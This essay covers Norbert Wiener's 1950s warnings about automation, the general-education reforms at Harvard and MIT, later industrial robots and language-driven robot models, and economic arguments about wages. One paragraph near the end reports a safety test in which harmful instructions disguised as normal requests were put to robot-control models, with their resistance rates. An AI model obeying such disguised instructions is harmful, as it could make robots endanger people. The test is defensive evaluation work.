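# Norbert Wiener on automation and broad education: the warnings of the 1950s and what followed

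## Wiener, cybernetics and the 1950s debate on general education

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for most of his life and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. From 1948 on he warned that automatic machines would take over routine judgment, and that much ordinary labour would then be worth little on the market. In the same years he argued against early specialisation and for broad schooling. He never presented these views as one theory, and later readers drew some of the links between them. Meanwhile, American universities were having their own debate about breadth, under the name of general education. It lasted from the Second World War through the 1950s.

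### A prodigy at MIT

Wiener was a famous child prodigy. When he was eleven, the *New York World* ran a page about him with the headline "The Most Remarkable Boy in the World", as his biographers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman recall in Technology and Society. His father Leo, who became professor of Slavic languages at Harvard, had taken him out of primary school and taught him mathematics and languages himself. According to Segal (1992), in *Norbert Wiener*, he finished high school at eleven and graduated from Tufts College at fourteen. He then began studying zoology at Harvard, but the laboratory work did not suit him, and he spent a year studying philosophy at Cornell. Harvard gave him a doctorate in philosophy in 1913, the year he turned nineteen.

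Wiener went to Cambridge to study logic with Bertrand Russell, but G. H. Hardy's lectures there turned him towards mathematics. He then taught in Maine, worked as an apprentice engineer in General Electric's turbine department, wrote for an encyclopedia and computed ballistic tables for the US Army. MIT hired him in 1919, and he stayed until his death. This was hardly a specialist's training, but his career was too unusual to show how other people should be educated.

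Much of Wiener's best mathematics used probability to describe irregular motion, such as the jostling of small particles in a fluid. During the Second World War he applied this work to anti-aircraft fire. A shell takes time to reach an aircraft, so a gunner has to aim at where the aircraft will be. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a radar-guided system that would predict that position and point the gun. The device never saw combat, according to Conway and Siegelman, but it changed what Wiener worked on. Bigelow introduced him to the engineering concept of feedback in 1941, and with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth he came to see feedback in the human nervous system as well.

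### Cybernetics, feedback and automation

The word "cybernetics" comes from the Greek for "steersman". In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) explained why he had classed control and communication together. Controlling someone means sending them a message, and the control works only if a message comes back showing that they have understood and obeyed. Wiener held that this is essentially the same when the order goes to a machine, so he regarded the theory of control as part of the theory of messages.

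That theory measures the information in a message as the negative logarithm of its probability, so less probable messages carry more information. A message that was certain to arrive carries none, and one with a probability of one in eight carries three units if the logarithm is to base two. In Wiener's own example, clichés carry less information than great poems. Conway and Siegelman claim that no rigorous science of communication existed before Wiener. He was more modest, and said the field had grown from ideas he shared with Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver.

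Feedback is the use of an action's measured result to correct the next action. Wiener's example is an elevator. If the third-floor door opened whenever the elevator was due there, a passenger could step into an empty shaft when the elevator was delayed. A sensor prevents this by letting the door open only when it detects the elevator, so the machine acts on its actual performance rather than its expected performance.

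Feedback can also go wrong, and Wiener used the anti-aircraft gun to show how. The gun swings easily when its grease is warm and soft, but lags behind its commands when cold stiffens the grease. A feedback element measures the lag and gives the gun an extra push in proportion, so that it behaves much the same in any weather. This correction must be limited, because if the push is too hard, the gun swings past its mark, the next correction swings it too far back, and the swings may grow until the system is useless.

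Automation here means the use of machines that run and correct a process with little or no human intervention. The ability to correct a process distinguishes these machines from clockwork automata, which are centuries old. Wiener's example of the older kind was the set of little figures that dance on top of a music box. They follow a pattern their maker fixed beforehand, regardless of what happens around them. The automatic machines of the 1940s had what he called sense organs, such as photoelectric cells, thermometers and tension gauges. These let a machine register what was happening around it, including the effects of its own work, and adjust. His examples of such machines included the guided missile, the automatic door at Pennsylvania Station in New York and the control apparatus of a chemical plant.

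### The refusal of military work

Wiener had helped turn such machines into weapons, but he stopped after the war. When a research scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of one of his wartime papers, he refused. The *Atlantic Monthly* printed his reply, *A Scientist Rebels*, in January 1947. Wiener (1947) wrote that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, scientists could no longer regard handing over information as innocent, and that the only practical use of guided missiles was to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He also objected to secrecy. Wartime restrictions had kept scientists from talking even to colleagues on the same project, and he argued that if the restrictions lasted into peacetime, they would leave scientists with no responsibility for what they made. He preferred censoring his own ideas to accepting censorship in which he had no part,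 and he did not expect to publish any more work that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

He admitted that the gesture would stop nobody, since the company could get the paper by other means. He wanted to raise the question in public and let other scientists decide for themselves. Most did not follow him. Steve Heims, a physicist turned historian who introduced the 1989 reprint of Wiener's book, writes that outside mathematics, colleagues regarded him as an eccentric at best.

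His own employer, however, was doing military research on a large scale. MIT (1949) reported, in a survey of its own affairs, that it received about $15.5 million from the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission in the fiscal year 1949, and that government-sponsored research cost more than one and a half times as much as all its other academic work. One of the survey's committees called secrecy a serious threat and objected to two large secret programmes because they cut their staff off from the rest of the institute, an objection close to Wiener's second complaint. Unlike Wiener, the committee accepted that the national interest might sometimes require secret work.

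### The writings

The *Bibliography of Norbert Wiener* runs to more than two hundred items, most of them mathematical. His views on machines, work and schooling are chiefly in six:

- *Cybernetics* (1948) set out the new science for technical readers, with warnings about its social effects among the equations.
- *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) put the same ideas to the general public without the mathematics; the revised edition of 1954 is more philosophical and less political.
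- *Ex-Prodigy* (1953), the first volume of his autobiography, tells of his childhood and youth.
- *I Am a Mathematician* (1956), the second volume, covers his later life and work.
- "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", in the journal *Science* in 1960, took his concerns to fellow scientists, some of whom had heard and disputed them at a meeting the year before.
- *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), his last book, takes up the ethical questions that arise where cybernetics touches on religion.

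### What Americans meant by general education

Wiener's warnings about machines reached a public that was already arguing about what schools should do. Time's *Education* column, reviewing the Harvard report of 1945, divided the debate into three groups by their slogans. Vocationalists wanted to teach young people a trade and raise their earning power. Followers of the philosopher John Dewey wanted to help them adjust to a complicated modern society. A third group wanted to pass on the wisdom of past ages.

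The lasting definitions of general and special education came from the Harvard Committee's *General Education in a Free Society* (1945). The report defined general education as the part of schooling concerned first with the student's life as a responsible human being and citizen, and special education as the part concerned with competence in some occupation. Vocational education is narrower than special education because it prepares a student for one particular job, while special education also includes the training of a physicist or a historian.

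The same subject could be taught as general or special education. Literature taught as a technical discipline becomes philology, which is as specialised as any laboratory science, and a physics course can be general if it aims to show how scientists reason. The Harvard Committee objected to introductory courses that specialists design for future specialists. In such a chemistry course, a young writer learns the groundwork for advanced study that he will never do.

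Harvard's president, James Bryant Conant, had chosen the word "general" over the older "liberal". Liberal education had begun in slave-owning societies such as Athens, where free men studied how to live and to govern while slaves learned trades. The committee's central argument was that everyone in a democracy both works and governs, and so needs both kinds of schooling. It therefore wanted general education to give citizens enough critical sense to tell an expert from a quack, since nobody can master every field and everyone must constantly trust doctors, plumbers and candidates for office.

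Another argument in the report, only a few lines long, comes closest to Wiener's subject. The committee wrote that specialised training makes people inflexible, and that techniques change so fast that the work a student has trained for may no longer be useful by the time he is ready to earn a living, or soon after. It therefore valued minds that can adjust. The committee gave no figures for this and did not mention automatic machines.

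The report proposed that Harvard College require students to take six of the sixteen courses for a bachelor's degree in the humanities, the sciences and the social sciences, according to Time. The Harvard Crimson's *General Education Committee Calls for Modification* listed the courses that every undergraduate would take: "Great Texts of Literature", "Western Thought and Institutions", and the principles of either physical or biological science. The committee defended these requirements against the objection that they took away students' liberty in the name of liberal education. It argued that being free to pick one's courses is different from being educated in the outlook of a free society, and that such an education needs a pattern. A few years later, a student committee under Robert Cole, of the class of 1952, found that the programme's success in its basic aims "cannot be said to be very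 great", as quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Student Council Endorses General Education Report*.

### Washington and MIT

The President's Commission on Higher Education's *Higher Education for American Democracy* appeared in 1947, in six volumes addressed to President Truman. George F. Zook chaired the commission, and at least two of its members, Lewis W. Jones and T. R. McConnell, had also advised the Harvard group. The commission was mainly concerned with increasing enrolment. It wanted the country to double the number of college students by 1960, make the first two years of college free at public institutions, and remove the barriers of race, religion and income that kept able students out. It largely agreed with the Harvard group that colleges had let specialised training crowd out the common body of learning that citizens of a democracy needed. But the commission was planning for millions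 of students, many of whom would leave after two years and go straight to work, so it wanted the same local colleges to offer both general and vocational studies.

MIT had a harder problem, since students went there to become engineers. Its Committee on Educational Survey, under Warren K. Lewis, started work in 1947 and reported in December 1949. It found that many students could graduate by routine learning. They could apply formulas to typical problems but lacked the judgment to handle an unusual one. MIT's proposed remedy was to put general aims first in the undergraduate years: intellectual power over routine procedures, basic principles over accumulated facts, and a broad understanding of nature and man over competence in a narrow field.

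It also proposed raising the humanities and social sciences from eight term-subjects to ten, or from about 16 to 20 per cent of a student's time, which was only the minimum that the American Society for Engineering Education recommended. It called for these fields to have their own school, equal in standing to engineering and science, arguing that able scholars would not come to teach what everyone treated as a service subject. An auxiliary committee on general education went further and proposed a new degree course, half science and engineering and half humanities and social science. The main committee liked the aims but put off the decision.

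MIT wanted breadth inside professional training, whereas Harvard treated it chiefly as a counterweight to that training. Real engineering problems have human and ethical sides, and engineers must usually decide before they have all the facts, so on this view an engineer who has never practised that sort of judgment is a poor one. The committee called this kind of training professional education and distinguished it sharply from vocational education, which teaches the particular skills of a narrow occupation. It also claimed that a grounding in fundamentals keeps a graduate valuable to industry when the demand for specialists fluctuates. Its evidence was the careers of MIT alumni, many of whom had done well in fields remote from their studies. But such men might have done well after almost any schooling, and the committee did not compare them with people trained more narrowly.

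MIT notes that many people regard the survey's reports as the founding documents of its modern undergraduate education. Wiener had taught there for thirty years by then, but there is no evidence that he contributed to the reports. He did not sign the one on staff environment, and he was not among the twelve people who wrote the Harvard report. The MIT survey collected staff opinions by questionnaire, so he may have sent in his views, but no record of this has been found. The *Bibliography of Norbert Wiener* lists no article by him on the reforms. It does list two earlier pieces whose titles suggest an interest in teaching, one from 1935 on mathematics in American secondary schools and one from 1938, in MIT's *Technology Review*, called "The Decline of Cookbook Engineering".

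## How the automatic factory would replace routine judgment

The Harvard Committee valued adaptable minds because techniques change so fast. Wiener described those techniques, which the committee had not, in the ninth chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He divided the history of machinery into two industrial revolutions. In the first, steam engines and later electric motors replaced muscle, until a labourer with a pick and shovel could at best pick up what the bulldozer had left. The second, which he thought had just begun, would replace routine judgment, meaning decisions that can be made by following rules set in advance. Most of the chapter is about engineering, and Wiener's main claim is that engineers had already solved the hard problems.

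### Control without power

Large early steam engines ran more economically than small ones, and mill owners had only shafts and belts to carry the power, so they crowded many looms into one shed around one engine. Electric motors work well in small sizes and wires waste little power, so every machine could have its own motor. Wiener thought motors even made cottage industry practical again in some trades. But a motor only supplies power, so a mechanic still had to watch the cutter on an ordinary lathe and adjust it by hand.

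Automatic control was difficult because the mechanisms that regulated a powerful machine usually needed a lot of power themselves. Wiener remembered crossing the ocean in 1915 on a ship that carried a row of hand-spoked wheels, six feet across, for use if the steering engine broke down. In a storm, it would have taken ten or more men to hold the course with them. The steering engine normally let one quartermaster do this by turning a light movement of his wheel into a heavy movement of the rudder. It was an amplifier, but it was made for a single job, and its output could exceed its input only by a limited amount.

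Mechanical calculators had the same trouble. Charles Babbage designed one in the nineteenth century with long trains of gears, which absorbed so much force that too little was left to turn the last ones. Vannevar Bush, an MIT engineer, solved this problem in his computing machine, the differential analyser, by putting mechanical amplifiers between the stages. They worked like a ship's hoist, where one man can raise tons of cargo by pulling on a rope wound round a turning drum.

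The vacuum tube did this far better. It lets a small voltage control a large current, and engineers can chain tubes together so that each amplifies the output of the last. They can therefore produce a control signal with less power than a radio set uses, then amplify it until it drives a steel-rolling mill. The part that makes the decisions can be as elaborate as they like, since it wastes almost no power. They can also connect much the same apparatus to a valve, a drill or a rudder.

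Wiener thought that vacuum tubes and feedback turned automation from a collection of separate inventions into a general method. Automatic screw machines had long made screws without tubes and with hardly any human attention, and photoelectric cells had checked the colour of canned pineapple, but the design of a screw machine was no help in building a machine to inspect pineapple. With tubes and feedback, engineers had what he called a "general policy" for building automatic machines of very different kinds. In effect, each machine would measure the work, compute a correction, amplify it and apply it. Wartime work on anti-aircraft guns had also prepared engineers for this by getting them used to sending messages to a machine instead of a person.

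Factories had used the idea of programming for some time. Frederick Taylor and Frank and Lillian Gilbreth had timed workers and broken their jobs into prescribed movements, and Wiener thought engineers could transfer such instructions to a machine. He recalled telling Bush as early as 1940 that the automatic factory was approaching. Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* quotes a passage of *Cybernetics* in which he wrote that it would come as soon as people were willing to put as much engineering effort into it as they had into radar.

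### The automobile plant

Wiener's main example of an automatic factory is a car plant, especially its assembly line, the part that employed the most people. A central computer controls the order of operations by following a "taping", his word for the program people feed into it. The taping may fix every step beforehand, or the machine may alter it or make a new one in response to what happens on the line.

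Instruments such as acidity meters, and condensers that measure the thickness of a moving sheet, would serve as the plant's sense organs. Instrument companies already made them for plants that people ran by hand, and they could send readings electrically over a distance, so the computer needed only a device to turn those readings into digits. Motors, clutches and valves, which Wiener called effectors, would act on the computer's output. He admitted that engineers would still have to invent some effectors to do what the human hand does with the help of the eye.

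Wiener proposed altering the car to make up for the machine's lack of a human hand and eye. If a machine has to drill a frame, for example, the makers leave a few metal lugs on the frame and machine them smooth. A photoelectric device detects spots of paint and guides the drill to roughly the right place. The drill then moves up against the lugs until it makes contact, firmly but not hard enough to do damage, which fixes its position exactly. Because people have prepared the frame this way, the machine needs only a few simple measurements and does not have to recognise a car frame. Wiener added that any competent engineer could think of a dozen other ways.

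The instruments also record the results of earlier operations, so the plant can correct its own work. Wiener compared the whole system to an animal, which has senses and muscles and can feel the position of its own limbs. He compared a computer without instruments to an isolated brain.

Paper making, which Wiener mentioned several times, is simple enough to serve as a numerical example. Suppose a mill wants paper 100 micrometres thick and the gauge reads 110. After each reading, the controller adjusts the pulp valve to remove a fraction *k* of the error, so an error of *e* becomes (1 − *k*)*e* at the next reading. The table gives the thickness at four successive readings for a gentle, a strong and an excessive correction.

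| Reading | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1.5 | *k* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 105 | 95 | 85 |
| 3 | 102.5 | 102.5 | 122.5 |
| 4 | 101.25 | 98.75 | 66.25 |

The gentle correction halves the error each time. The strong correction makes the paper too thin, then too thick, but the thickness eventually settles. The excessive correction makes each swing 50% larger than the last, as happens with an over-corrected gun. The thickness settles whenever *k* is between 0 and 2. The controller needs no information about the cause of the error, so the same rule corrects errors caused by thicker pulp or a worn roller.

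Delay makes this harder. A real gauge sits downstream of the valve, so its readings are late. Suppose the controller always acts on the previous reading, so that the next error equals the current error minus *k* times the previous one. A correction of *k* = 1, which would put the paper right in one step if there were no delay, now gives errors of 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10, repeating forever. To prevent this, the mill must make smaller corrections or move the gauge closer to the valve.

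In Wiener's automatic factory, a computer would also do the inspector's job. In sequential analysis, a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed, an inspector tests items one at a time and compares the running count of defects with two limits. He accepts the batch if the count falls to the lower limit, rejects it if the count reaches the upper one, and otherwise tests another item. A statistician has to work out the limits, but a clerk can apply them without understanding them, and Wiener argued that a computer could too. He applied the same reasoning to routine judgment in general: if people can think out a policy in advance, they can program a machine to follow it. He thought this especially valuable in oil refineries and nuclear works, where it is better to decide beforehand what to do in an emergency than to rely on the excited judgment of whoever is there.

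### Costs and clerks

Wiener argued in the early 1950s that computers would not be too expensive for factories. He put the price of the large research machines at hundreds of thousands of dollars, which he said a really large factory could afford. Much of that price went to design, because almost every machine was a new model. If a manufacturer settled on one design and built ten or twenty, Wiener doubted that each would cost more than tens of thousands. A smaller machine, good enough to control a factory, would probably cost no more than a few thousand. Each computer also contains many copies of the same parts, so an order for a few dozen machines is enough to justify mass-producing the parts.

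Different plants could use the same standard computer, because its taping, or programming, would fit it to each job. Writing the taping would take a highly skilled specialist, but he would do it more or less once, and the factory would spread his fee over an enormous output. Wiener therefore treated this cost as negligible.

Wiener wrote that the machine "plays no favorites between manual labor and white-collar labor", and he expected the same computer to take over much of the office. A computer that controlled the line would already hold many of the figures the cost accountants needed, and it could also do a good part of the filing. It could not read letters from outside, so customers might send punched cards instead, or the firm might employ "extremely low-grade labor" to copy the letters onto cards. The copying would prepare a letter for the machine, as the lugs did a car frame.

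### Limits and dates

Wiener did not expect automatic control to reach every trade. Some businesses were too small to afford the equipment, and in others the work was so varied that almost every job would need new taped instructions. He could imagine the wholesale grocer and the car manufacturer using machines that replaced judgment, but not the corner grocery or the corner garage. Farm labourers were partly protected because they covered a lot of ground, tended different crops and had to cope with the weather. Even so, large farms were already beginning to depend on machines that picked cotton and burned weeds.

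The limits Wiener described are mostly about money, and he did not claim that a machine could never do these kinds of work. If a taping costs $1,000 and serves 100,000 identical car doors, it adds one cent to the cost of each door, but if it serves a single repair, it adds $1,000 to the cost of that repair.

Wiener gave a "rough estimate" of ten to twenty years for the new tools to become established, and admitted that he was no expert on the economics. A 1950 press report that Afflictor reprints already quotes the estimate, so it dates from the first edition and implies a date between 1960 and 1970. He thought a war with a major power such as Russia would shorten this to within five years, because the infantry would take men from the factories and the government would have to replace them. His precedent was radar, which had taken about two years to become effective on the battlefield, and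 he judged that automatic control was as far along as radar had been in 1939. After such a war, many people would know how to build automatic factories, and industrialists could buy the government's surplus equipment.

### What factories did

MIT demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in 1952, between the two editions of Wiener's book. The machine read cutter positions from punched tape, moved the cutter with motors, and used feedback to check that it had arrived. The US Air Force paid for the work because aircraft makers needed parts with complicated shapes. Military demand therefore did speed up automation, although the great war that Wiener had in mind never came.

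Office machines arrived just as early. General Electric began using a Univac computer for payroll at its Louisville appliance plant in 1954. In 1961 General Motors installed the first industrial robot, the Unimate, to lift hot metal castings in New Jersey. Wiener's price estimate for a factory controller was too low, but not absurdly so. Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-8, a small computer that could control a plant, sold for about $18,000 in 1965, several times his figure but far less than the research machines cost.

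The tools existed within Wiener's ten to twenty years, but they spread much more slowly. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the world's factories had a record five million industrial robots in 2025. That was more than double the number in 2018, about half a century after Wiener's period ended. Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, 59 per cent of them in China, and the federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029. Wiener's phrase "come into their own" is too vague to be plainly wrong, but if he meant that automatic machines would be doing most of the routine work in factories by 1970, his prediction was decades too early.

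The price of the machines is probably not the main reason. Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026* values a year's robot installations at $16.7 billion. That comes to roughly $30,000 per robot, or a little over $2,000 in 1950 dollars. But a factory also has to pay for grippers, safety barriers and engineers to program the robot and fit it into the line, and these often cost more than the robot does. Wiener had dismissed this expense as a one-off. The Unimate, for example, could not see and repeated a stored series of positions, so the castings had to be in the right place every time. For decades most robots needed parts to be positioned for them in this way, and people had to redo the arrangement whenever the product changed.

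The International Federation of Robotics (2026) uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition, which requires an industrial robot to be "reprogrammable" and "multipurpose". This is Wiener's standard machine with a changeable taping, or program. In practice, a robot usually did the same job for years because changing the job was expensive.

Wiener therefore predicted the limits of automation better than its timing. Car makers, his own example, are still the largest users of robots in Germany, and they bought almost half of the robots that Brazil installed in 2025. The federation expects easier programming and integration to open automation to "new applications and customer groups", which suggests that the difficulty of both had kept those customers out. Supermarkets began scanning barcodes in 1974. Barcodes serve the same purpose as Wiener's lugs, because the manufacturer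 marks the packet so that the machine does not have to recognise what is in it. Here too, the big chains could afford scanners long before corner shops could.

Numerical control was a partial exception to Wiener's expectation that small firms with varied work would be safe from automation. Aircraft parts come in small batches, for which a new tape was cheaper than a new set of jigs and cams. But programming took a specialist's time and the early controllers were expensive, so most small workshops didn't adopt the machines until microprocessors made the controllers cheap, from the 1970s on.

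### Instructions in ordinary language

The robots described so far need a person to specify their movements, or at least the rules for them. A vision-language-action model removes much of this work. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes* explains that such a model combines image recognition, language processing and the control of movement. It turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary words into motor commands, then uses feedback from the cameras to revise them. Nobody has to write out the steps, because the model has learned from examples how to handle objects, and it can apply some of what it learned to new ones.

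Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026, can coordinate a humanoid robot's legs, torso, arms and hands from one prompt. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reported that the model could also tie knots and seal a ziplock bag with a five-fingered, 22-joint hand. This comes close to the effector that Wiener said engineers had yet to invent. The announcement, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), also lists teamwork among the skills that the company is teaching robots.

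Its successor has worked in car factories, the setting Wiener discussed. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the new model on 10 November 2026, and *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives details from the company's post. Google DeepMind, the robot maker Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz ran a proof of concept on working production lines at Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, took metal brackets from bins of loose parts in the order the line needed them and put each in its place in a sorted container, succeeding 96 per cent of the time. One model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

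The brackets lay loose in their bins, so the robot had to find each one by sight and work out how to grasp it. That is a real advance on lugs and spots of paint. But the company did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the task took or how fast the line was running, so the result is hard to judge. A 96 per cent success rate could mean 24 successes in 25 attempts or 960 in 1,000, and the smaller trial would be compatible with a true rate of only about 80 per cent. If the figure is for single brackets, the robot would fill a container of ten without a mistake only about two times in three. A person may be able to correct the mistakes, but the factory would still have to employ someone to do it.

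The robot also needed further training for its particular job. Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that a few weeks of this post-training had greatly improved the model's performance, and that performance dropped only slightly on the real production line, according to 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*. A few weeks is reasonable for a task that a car plant repeats all year, but a garage could not spend that long preparing a robot for one repair.

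In office work, the limit Wiener saw on automating varied jobs has largely gone. A general language model can answer a complaint, check an invoice and then summarise a contract, and the only new taping it needs is a sentence or two of instructions. It reads the letter as it arrives, so nobody has to copy it onto a card. The limit on small firms has weakened too, because the corner grocer can rent the model by the month instead of buying a computer the size of a room. These models also write programs, which was the job Wiener had reserved for "a professional man of a very specialized type". They do much that falls outside his definition of routine judgment, since nobody could have written the rules for summarising every contract in advance.

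The limits on automation have moved less for physical work. A garage can already use a language model to help diagnose a fault from the customer's description. To free a rusted bolt behind an exhaust pipe, it would need a strong, dexterous and reliable robot, cheap enough for a business that might use it for an hour a day. Being able to instruct a robot in plain language does not make it cheaper. Digital Watch reports that the International Federation of Robotics expects humanoids will have to prove their efficiency in real workplaces. On farms, machines still have to cope with mud, weather and uneven ground. Large farms were the first to adopt satellite-guided tractors, as Wiener would have expected, but milking robots spread mainly among small and medium family dairies.

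Ordinary language also lets anyone who can speak to a robot try to talk it into something dangerous, which was not possible with punched tape. Alongside the new model, DeepMind released a test of hundreds of harmful instructions disguised as normal requests. 凤凰网 reports that Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's general models, resisted 99.5 per cent of these attacks, compared with 82 per cent for Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planning model from July. Argon's score does not apply to Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moved the arms at Mercedes.

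## Why Wiener expected ordinary labour to lose its price

Wiener thought that if a computer could follow any policy people had thought out in advance, employers would have reason to pay a person almost nothing to do the same. In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, part of which Radical Notes reprints, he argued from the first industrial revolution. No American labourer with a pick and shovel could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel, and machines that made routine decisions would devalue the brain in the same way. Skilled carpenters and dressmakers had to some extent survived the first revolution, and skilled scientists and administrators might survive the second. But once the second was complete, the average person would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy".

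### Machines as slave labour

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor", whatever feelings it might have. Its owner pays to buy it and keep it running but pays no wages, so free workers who compete with it must work on the same terms as slaves. In *Cybernetics* he called competition the key word. He allowed that it might be good for machines to take over disagreeable work, but objected to judging them only by the money they saved.

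The comparison is less exact than Wiener thought, but correcting it strengthens his case. Slaves were expensive. By 1860 a young male field hand sold for well over a thousand dollars in New Orleans, because buyers bid up to what they expected his work to earn, and anyone who hired him by the year paid accordingly. The owner kept most of the difference between what the man produced and what he ate. High prices could not bring in many more slaves, because Congress had banned their import from 1808. But manufacturers can build more machines whenever the price exceeds the cost of making them, and competition pushes the price down towards that cost. A worker may therefore be worse off competing with a machine than with a slave.

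*Cybernetics* describes the end of the process, and the 1950 book forecasts how it would begin. Wiener expected the demand for purely repetitive factory work to stop abruptly. Manufacturers would install the new machines wherever they brought an immediate profit, ignoring the long-term damage as he thought the lumber and mining companies had. He predicted that the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke" and ruin many industries, possibly including the ones that had automated.

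Wiener did not explain how automation could ruin the firms that profited from it. The usual reasoning is that people without wages stop buying, so a manufacturer who has cut his costs may still lose his customers. But each manufacturer gains by automating early, and Wiener noted that a manufacturer could take a quick profit and get out before the crash. He thought the end of repetitive work might be good in the long run, if people used their leisure better than they had used radio and the movies.

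### A ceiling on wages

Wiener gave no formula, but the core of his argument fits on one line. Suppose a machine makes a unit of some product at a cost *c*, which covers its purchase, power, repairs and programming, and a worker makes *q* units an hour. By hiring the worker for an hour, an employer avoids spending *c* × *q* on the machine. The highest wage *w* that he will pay is therefore

*w* = *c* × *q*

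If a steam shovel costs $5 an hour, including its crew and fuel, and digs 100 cubic yards an hour, each yard costs 5 cents. A man who digs one yard an hour is then worth at most 5 cents an hour to the contractor.

The same thing can happen gradually. For example, a clerk might check ten invoices an hour. The 1950 US federal minimum wage of 75 cents an hour can serve as a rough living wage.

| Machine's cost per invoice | Highest hourly wage an employer will pay | Can the clerk live on it? |
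|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | $2.00 | Yes |
| 10 cents | $1.00 | Yes |
| 7.5 cents | $0.75 | Just |
| 5 cents | $0.50 | No |
| 2 cents | $0.20 | No |

If clerks earn $1 an hour and check ten invoices in that time, the machine makes no difference to them until it can check an invoice for 10 cents. Their pay then falls with the machine's cost, and below 7.5 cents an invoice the job disappears. A clerk who learns to check twenty invoices an hour can keep his job until the cost reaches 3.75 cents, but if the cost falls by 30 per cent a year, doubling his speed keeps him employed only about two years longer.

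The argument so far covers only a single task. A worker whose task has become worthless may still have other abilities to sell. Wiener had to assume otherwise, and his own precedent is weak support for that assumption. He wrote that a man with only physical power to offer already had nothing worth buying, yet the 1950 census counted more than three million labourers outside farming and mining. Their employers were paying for sight, dexterity and some common sense as well as strength.

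### The economists' reply

Jonah Sinick examined Wiener's forecasts in a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of AI. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* (Sinick, 2013) uses an example from the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, to show how displaced workers find other work. A hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so thirty units make ten of each. If automation halves the labour in a hot dog, the same thirty units make fifteen of each. If each unit is one person, five of the twenty people making hot dogs move to the bakery, and everyone has more to eat.

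Further automation need not undo this. If a hot dog takes only a tenth of a unit, the thirty workers can make about 27 of each, with 27 workers in the bakery. But customers have to want the extra food. If ten hot dogs are all they can eat, the first round of automation leaves work for only twenty people, and the other ten are unemployed unless everyone works shorter hours. The example also assumes that the machine cannot bake. If it can, the same limit on pay applies to the workers who move to the bakery.

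Demand also affects employment within a single trade. When a machine halves the labour in each unit, sales must double for the trade to keep all its workers. Cheap cloth sold so well that the number of American factory weavers grew for much of the nineteenth century, although each yard took far less labour. People do not eat twice as much when food gets cheaper, and farm employment fell while harvests grew.

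Comparative advantage is a stronger reply, because it applies even if machines are better at everything. Suppose a machine can check 100 invoices or pack 20 parcels in an hour, while a person can do ten of either. In the time each takes to pack a parcel, the machine could check five invoices and the person only one, so it makes sense for the person to pack parcels. If machines are scarce and firms pay $10 an hour to rent one, packing a parcel by machine costs 50 cents, and a person who packs ten an hour can earn up to $5 an hour.

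If manufacturers then build as many machines as anyone wants, and the rent falls to 40 cents an hour, packing a parcel by machine costs 2 cents. The person still has a comparative advantage in parcels, but nobody will pay them more than 20 cents an hour to pack them. In general, if *r* is the machine's hourly rent, *m* its hourly output and *q* the person's hourly output, the most anyone will pay the person per hour is *r* × *q*/*m*. Comparative advantage directs people to the task where *q*/*m* is highest, which is one half for parcels and one tenth for invoices, but it doesn't stop *r* from falling.

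A commenter on Sinick's essay made much the same objection, that the wage in a perfectly efficient market might be a penny an hour. Sinick replied that nobody would work for a cent, so the wage would have to be higher. This does not follow, because if workers refuse a cent and no employer will offer more, they will simply not be hired.

A better reply is that 20 cents would buy more than it used to. If packing a parcel costs 2 cents, an hour's pay still buys the packing of ten parcels, as many as the person could pack alone in that time. In a competitive market, pay measured in the goods and services that machines also supply cannot fall below what people produce unaided. Workers struggle to afford things that machines do not make cheaper, above all land and whatever needs a lot of it, such as housing and food. Wiener's conclusion therefore holds only if wages fall faster than the cost of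 living.

Herbert Simon, a social scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, made the optimistic case in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965). He expected machines to be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years, yet he still expected full employment and rising pay. He argued that labour would stay scarce because firms can build more machines but not more people, and that the gains from better machines would go mainly to wages unless the return on capital rose. People would keep the jobs where machines had the smallest advantage, especially those that needed eyes, hands and legs together in untidy surroundings. In 1966, the year a national commission on automation took a similarly calm view, Simon wrote to *The New York Review of Books* that automation was a "bogeyman" that distracted people from real problems.

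Simon's argument works as long as machines need people to work with them, because better machines then make an hour of human work more valuable. But a machine that can replace a person entirely adds to the supply of labour, so labour stops being scarce and wages fall along with the cost of renting the machine. If machines had become as capable as Simon predicted, his forecast about wages would probably have been wrong.

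In 1983 Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics, argued that a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions, which is close to what Wiener meant by routine judgment. Human labour would then become less important, he argued, as horses had when farmers bought tractors. Accepting lower wages would only delay this, just as smaller rations of oats might have delayed the switch to tractors.

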